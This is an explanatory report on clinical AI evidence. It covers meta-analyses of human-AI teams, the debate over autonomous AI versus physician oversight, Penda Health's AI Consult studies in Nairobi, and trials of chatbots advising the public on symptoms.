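Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small-scale human checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The better of the two is also a demanding standard, because experimenters identify it after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose in advance.

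Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in 2025 and concluded that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the review also found that AI usually improved clinicians' performance, and that considering its output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing a case from clinician to AI or the reverse.

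Other reviews sound more favourable, often because they use an easier comparison. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human-AI teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patients' outcomes. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* cites a review in which teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone, a finding that conflicts with the larger analyses.

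Combinations of doctors and AI have done better at producing text than at choosing between options. In the 2024 analysis, combinations gained 0.19 on such creative tasks, though chance could explain the gain. In a recent medical study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical soundness of explanations about end-of-life care. They gave a score of 4 or more to about 85% of AI drafts revised by a doctor, 65% of explanations by doctors alone and 53% of those by AI alone. A doctor can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no diagnosis.

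### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at the task, which would lower *c* just when supervision is supposed to protect patients. The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen.

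The study included only colonoscopies done without the AI software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is worrying, but the study's design was weak. It had no comparison centres that never got the software, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. Heavier workload may have played a part, because hurried doctors find fewer adenomas and the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, 74% more than in the first. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and looked less carefully when it was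 absent, a habit that might reverse quickly. It is still unknown whether something similar happens to diagnostic reasoning when doctors use a language model.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue as follows:

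1. Language models already match or beat doctors at five kinds of mental work: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. The gap will grow, because AI is improving while doctors lose skill by relying on it.
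4. AI alone is therefore likely to give better care at these tasks than doctors, with or without AI.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and accept that people must still do physical procedures.

They base the first step on results such as those of OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases. Twenty doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. They base the second on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the review of 52 studies and the GPT-4 trial. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine, which appeared in about 75% of studies and was strongest among experts.

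Two of the essay's four authors could profit from autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. A follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, discloses the investment in Curai and describes the company's current model as doctors supervising AI assistants. The commentator Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, but he found the central claim plausible. These interests are a reason to look more closely at the original essay's choice of evidence. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates synopsis for doctors, reports that the essay dismisses an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay's own best-known example of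 a doctor worsening a model's performance uses GPT-4, which is also an older model.

Emanuel illustrated the second step in an interview for Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, saying that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's corrections are more likely to be errors than improvements. At that accuracy, a doctor who fixes half of the AI's mistakes cancels out that benefit by wrongly overruling one correct answer in about 2,000. But no study in this report has found a clinical model that accurate on real patients.

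### Replies to the essay

Ranji objects that most of the evidence concerns separate steps, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, often for simulated patients. Such process measures often leave out trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji wants trials in real clinics that compare patients' outcomes. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly called the claim unproven. Emanuel agrees that such trials are necessary, and says that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment is hindering them.

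The written cases also depend on human work. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in theirs, so "AI alone" in that trial means an AI working from a doctor's account of the patient. Google's AMIE system partly answers this objection to the essay, because it questioned actors playing patients and ranked the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, against 66% for primary-care doctors. But those doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat and could not examine anyone.

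The American Medical Association responded with a framework that keeps doctors responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and each patient's goals. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that nobody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He may be right, and patients' wishes matter, but his point does not address the claim that doctors make a better model's decisions worse when they correct them. The association represents doctors, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

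Three months earlier, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ, had criticized the same safeguard on different grounds. The World Health Organization and regulators in America and Europe recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, which assumes that busy clinicians can look after patients and also catch a complex system's mistakes.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a thyroid nodule that a specialist thinks is harmless but an AI flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may mean a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the AI turns out to be right. A doctor under this pressure may accept more of the AI's correct advice but also more of its wrong advice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that relying on doctors to review the AI's advice shifts responsibility for safety to them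 from developers. Like Emanuel's group, they think a doctor's review is an unreliable safeguard, but they worry that AI will harm patients, while Emanuel's group is concerned about patients being denied it.

### Dividing the cases

A clinic can let the AI decide some cases and give doctors the others, rather than having doctors check every case or none. In an invented example, an AI has high confidence in 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 776 of them right (97%). It has low confidence in the other 200 and gets 124 right (62%), so its overall accuracy is 90%.

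| Who decides the 200 unsure cases | Right answers per 1,000 | Cases for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 900 | 0 |
| Doctors who are right in 75% of them | 926 | 200 |
| Doctors who are right in 60% of them | 896 | 200 |

Doctors who are right on 75% of these cases raise the total, even if they are less accurate than the AI overall, because they only need to be better than the AI on the cases they receive. The outcome in the last row is a danger because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

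Agarwal and colleagues used their data to estimate the best way to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and AI. Under the best division, most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few went to a radiologist with AI. The model alone did better than radiologists who could see its prediction when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, but radiologists did better when its prediction was uncertain. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI.

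Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, has proposed a process based on it in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report from Rajpurkar's talk that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident. To use this process, a service would have to record each clinician's judgement and confidence before showing any advice.

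An earlier study, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, tested a similar division of work. A model first checked chest X-rays for signs of a severe lung injury and passed the uncertain cases to a doctor. For eight of the nine doctors, the combination was more accurate than the doctor alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

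Both results come from combining readings of old images, so they don't measure how dividing cases between the AI and doctors could change people's behavior in a working clinic. Doctors who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what is normal, and nobody would see the AI's confident mistakes (24 in the example above). A service could check for these by sending doctors a random sample of the confident cases. Autonomous eye screening already takes the doctor out of the first reading, but a specialist still examines the people it refers.

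### Kasparov's claim, or one process?

The essay's second step contradicts Kasparov's first claim, that a weak human with a machine and a better process can beat a strong machine. The step is false as a general rule. In the Italian knee-scan study, both models were more accurate than the average radiologist, yet a majority vote of two radiologists and the weaker model beat both models. In the chest X-ray data, a statistical combination of the radiologists' estimates and the model's predictions was also better than either alone.

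Almost all the evidence behind the step comes from one process, in which a person receives the AI's output and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the arrangements that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024 worked this way. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

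The essay gives good reasons not to have one doctor approve or overrule a better model on each case. It does not refute Kasparov's second claim, that process can matter more than the skill of the people involved, and the two GPT-4 diagnosis trials give that claim some support.

It may still be right about the first claim for many tasks. A process can only correct mistakes that the model makes, and o1's score on the written cases could rise by only 3 points. If the written case is accurate and complete, a doctor's review probably adds little to the best current models and may do harm. People have more to offer when the record is wrong or incomplete. A fair test would randomly assign real patients to AI alone, to a doctor who has the final say over the AI, or to a division of cases between the two that is fixed in advance, and count how many recovered in each group.

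## AI Consult in Nairobi's primary care clinics

The language models in the previous section mostly advised doctors on written cases. In Nairobi, a model called AI Consult has checked clinicians' work while their patients were still in the clinic. Two large studies of it found that notes and treatment plans improved, but neither showed that patients recovered better.

### The clinics and the tool

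Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice but is not a doctor. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* that the team may see five or six patients an hour and often has no specialist to consult.

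The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, ran only when the officer pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, and that use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. They tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they made when they felt sure.

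Officers did not always choose well among AI Consult's suggestions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 records from this version. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the officer's first draft was absent from the final notes.

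The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit without waiting for a request:

1. The officer fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next part.
2. The record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad notes.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
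4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision as it is.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first considered running them when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced so many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold for them to avoid alert fatigue.

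### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half of the officers at each clinic to the new version, and the software ran silently for the rest. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, marked clinically important errors in the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

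The table shows how much less often officers with AI Consult made errors. In March, after a month of getting used to the tool, Penda began a campaign to get officers to act on its warnings.

| Errors in | First month | From March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

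The published figures for the later period imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

When two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. They worked from the notes alone, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where it is hardest to tell a fuller note from better care. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote most of the paper.

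Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% did not answer. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the non-AI group did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain.

### How Penda got officers to act on warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the visit was red. Fixing the problem normally turned the warning yellow or green. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in red, so officers who could see the warnings were fixing few more of the flagged problems than officers who could not.

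Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings and found most of them sound. In March they began what they call active deployment, which had three parts:

- **Connection.** Branch managers and a respected officer at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and weaknesses and coached colleagues one to one. Training sessions went through real cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care.
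- **Measurement.** Managers followed how each officer responded to warnings and offered personal coaching.
- **Incentives.** Officers learned their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them. Managers gave recognition to the officers and clinics that used the tool well.

Coaches also asked officers to type their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicines.

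The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Some officers reduced their rate to zero, but the rate rose again towards the end among those who ignored the most warnings.

OpenAI called this work crucial for uptake. It probably was, but Penda also repaired the software during the first month, after staff sitting in on visits noticed that replies arrived too late. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had issued several red warnings advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings were not yet appearing reliably, and Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen these.

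The study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software. Diagnostic and treatment errors fell more in the later period, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. The fall in visits ending in red is much clearer. However, the model's rating is based only on the notes, so an officer can clear a warning either by examining the patient again or by typing that the examination was normal. The colours did give some information about care, as the panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green.

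### The randomised trial

A second study, funded by the Gates Foundation, began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It was a cluster-randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, and 52 of the officers had AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after three and 14 days.

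The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a wrong prescription, a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted, also without knowing who had the tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
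| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

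The notes clearly improved. The family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The model cost about four cents a patient, not counting the rest of the record system, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents a patient lower with the tool. However, the researchers did not find better use of antibiotics for fever or of malaria drugs, and officers with the tool diagnosed no more high blood pressure or child malnutrition than those without it.

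### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although failures were slightly more common in the group with the tool. The raw percentages compare all the patients in one group with all those in the other. The adjusted figure leans on comparisons within the same clinic. The two can point in opposite directions if the group with the tool had more of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails, as in this invented example:

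| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 2,400 (3.0%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic. The total still looks worse with the tool because 60% of the patients in the tool group went to clinic A, compared with 30% of the other patients.

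Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their figures, but the uneven split of patients between the groups at some clinics is a likely cause. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figure was the trial's main result and is probably the better estimate, but the trial had only 196 failures across 16 clinics, so there were few to compare within each clinic.

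### What officers did with red warnings

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

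Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of it. Many had presumably fixed one problem and left another. Officers seem to have relied too little on advice that was usually right.

The panel may have been too strict because it saw only the notes, while an officer might have known, for example, that a patient could not afford a test. Advice can also be correct but unhelpful. Njeri told WEMU that the tool's advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

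Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to measure its effect in ordinary conditions. Officers may have done less with it than in the earlier study. In that study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and officers seemed to spend the extra time dealing with warnings. In the trial, the medians were the same. (The two studies may have measured time differently.)

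### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% without the tool to 1% with it, so it could not detect a modest benefit. The rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had planned for, although they say that failures were rarer than they had expected.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

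*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. For a fall from 2% to 1%, that is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The researchers multiplied by 1.5 to allow for this, and assumed that they would lose touch with 10% of patients. Those steps give about 7,700 patients in the two groups together, and the researchers aimed for 9,000. The same calculation for smaller effects and rarer outcomes gives:

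| Effect to detect | Rate without the tool | Rate with it | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of treatment failures prevented | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| A quarter prevented | 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| A tenth prevented | 2% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| A quarter of admissions and deaths prevented | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

When an outcome is rare, a trial needs twice as many patients if the outcome is half as common, and roughly four times as many if the effect is half as large. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

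A larger trial would need more officers as well as more patients. The allowance for similarity among an officer's patients is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. An allowance of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies that *ρ* is about 0.0056. However many patients an officer sees, they provide no more information than 1/*ρ*, or about 178, unrelated patients. The trial's 103 officers could therefore provide the equivalent of at most about 18,000 unrelated patients, but detecting a one-quarter reduction in failures takes about 21,600. If these assumptions are right, Penda could not detect such an effect with 103 officers, no matter how long the trial ran.

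### A comparison with doctors who saw the patients

The panels in Nairobi judged the quality of care from notes. An experiment in Nigeria tested whether doctors who had examined the patients themselves would agree with such judgements. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. Because of an error in the record system, the grades are usable for only 491 patients. Since a doctor treated everyone, the experiment could not show whether the model's advice changed anyone's health.

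The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The revised plans left out a necessary medicine slightly less often, but they included more tests that the doctors thought useless. Laboratory results supported the doctors' view of the tests, since only one of the 27 added tests for anaemia and one of the 15 for urinary infections came back positive.

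Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 of these patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the revisions cut that by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients recorded a drop of less than four points, which could be chance. The researchers had chosen these patients because the first grades were poor or differed a lot between the two plans, so the gap may be smaller among patients in general. The academic doctors may have been right, as much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which does most of its harm later.

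The health workers in Kano followed 34% of the model's recommendations, but they were not much better than chance at picking the useful ones. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining doctor's, compared with 58% of the ones they followed. Persuading them to follow more would probably have done little good.

### Why the trial showed no clear benefit

The best explanation for the Nairobi result is probably that the tool had a small benefit, which the trial could not detect and which was reduced when officers did not follow good advice. It is also quite possible that the tool had no effect. The raw failure rates were nearly equal, prescribing did not clearly improve, and the Kano results suggest that notes can improve more than care does. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate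 towards the average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence of a benefit.

The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that is right, the model's fees come to about $8 per failure prevented, so even a small effect could be worth having. The trial may also have understated the effect, because many officers in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult, and officers seem to learn from it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which at least one part got a red warning on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool.

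Officers fully followed so little of the tool's advice that this probably reduced its benefit. The trial cannot show by how much, because it did not compare officers who received Penda's coaching with officers who had the tool alone.

Recovery also depends on what happens outside the visit. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses get better on their own, so better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Patients also may not take what the officer prescribes.

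Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. A patient who expected an antibiotic and did not get one may be more likely to come back, and the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure even if withholding the antibiotic was better care.

Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to his chest and hear a murmur. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If Njeri had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine when the researchers phoned 14 days later.

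## Chatbots advising members of the public

The clinical officers in Nairobi could compare AI Consult's advice with the patient in front of them. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to choose what to type, judge the reply and decide what to do, usually with no clinician to catch a mistake. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). About a third of adults use AI for health advice, according to a poll cited in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026).

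### Ten scenarios and three models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

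The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain in 2024. Each played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it to choose a level of care and name the conditions.

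| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | at most about 48% | about the same |

People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The 48% in the table is a rough calculation from that ratio. People in all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

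The fall from 95% to about a third was in naming the illness. Knowing where to go for help matters more to a patient, and the models were much worse at this. Without a user involved, they were right in 56.3% of cases on average, so someone who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still have made the wrong choice in more than four cases in ten.

Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

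### What went wrong in the conversations

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, so no more than about half of those who had seen a correct suggestion used it. Even if the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and participants had still used half of the correct suggestions, only about 48% of participants would have named one, roughly the same share as in the control group.

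Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants added more later. One person in the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The model's advice to the second participant was wrong even without the missing detail, because the symptoms they both described can also mean meningitis.

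The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

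Models also gave too much weight to an incidental phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", or added wrong suggestions after giving right ones. Some participants noticed these mistakes and redirected the conversation.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. An exam question already contains the relevant facts in medical language, and the test ends when the model picks an answer. The test therefore cannot measure whether a patient would have supplied those facts or acted on the answer.

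The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, better than real people on both measures. Their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the simulated and real results.

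The simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten got it wrong. Copies of one model probably describe symptoms similarly, while people differ in what they notice, leave out and already believe. The simulated patients also had instructions to act as if they knew no medicine, but they could probably still follow a medical explanation better than many people can.

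*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing the earlier part of the conversation, including whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

### Old models and healthy participants

According to KIOS, OpenAI objected that the study used an older model and said it has since fixed some of the problems. All three models are long out of date. But they named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full facts, so greater medical knowledge could have improved that score only slightly. Newer models could help more by asking better questions, giving clearer answers and choosing the right level of care more often. Bean and colleagues think newer models would do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would too.

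The participants were also acting, and it is hard to say which way this biased the results. Someone who is really ill can answer follow-up questions that the script does not cover and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The participants had a full written description of their symptoms, which no real patient has, and many still left out important parts.

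The comparison may also favour chatbots less than it would elsewhere, because people in Britain have a good free health website. The doctor Robert Wachter told KIOS that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing, which is the alternative for many people who cannot afford or reach a doctor.

### Newer models tested without users

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 written cases to test how well it triages, or decides how soon a patient needs care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also advised a doctor's visit in 65% of responses about people who could have stayed at home.

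The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. The chatbot underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and a dangerous complication of diabetes in five of 32. It made no such mistake in 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. The figure is a poor estimate of how often it underrates emergencies in general, but underrating severe asthma is still dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses to a man with suicidal thoughts, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results.

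Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera blamed much of the result on the test's format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot answer with one of four letters, without letting it ask questions first. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, the five models chose the right level of care 70.1% of the time when the messages were written as a patient might write them, compared with 63.6% in the exam format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used language models to write the scenarios and grade the free answers.

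A free-form answer may be harder for the user to follow. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 answered a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, a list of reasons to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A grader can work out the main recommendation in such a reply, but a worried person may remember only the reassuring part.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the expected level of care in 77.3% of responses. In high-risk cases it recommended too little care 8% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These scores look better than those of the 2024 models, although the scenarios differ. But the models were tested alone, and in Bean's study such scores were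 poor predictors of how well people did.

### Changing the conversation

Google's researchers tested a more structured conversation on people who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One group had a chatbot with minimal instructions. For the others, the chatbot worked through a set of steps:

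1. ask about the visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history;
2. explain what is likely to happen at the appointment;
3. answer general health questions;
4. suggest what to ask the doctor;
5. write a summary.

After the structured conversation, 73.8% of survey respondents felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the plain one. Doctors who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones. Both kinds of conversation used the same model, so the difference came from how it ran the conversation.

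Only 1,656 of the 5,960 randomised participants started the study, and the survey covers about half of the conversations analysed. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings, so a conversation that felt helpful was not necessarily thorough.

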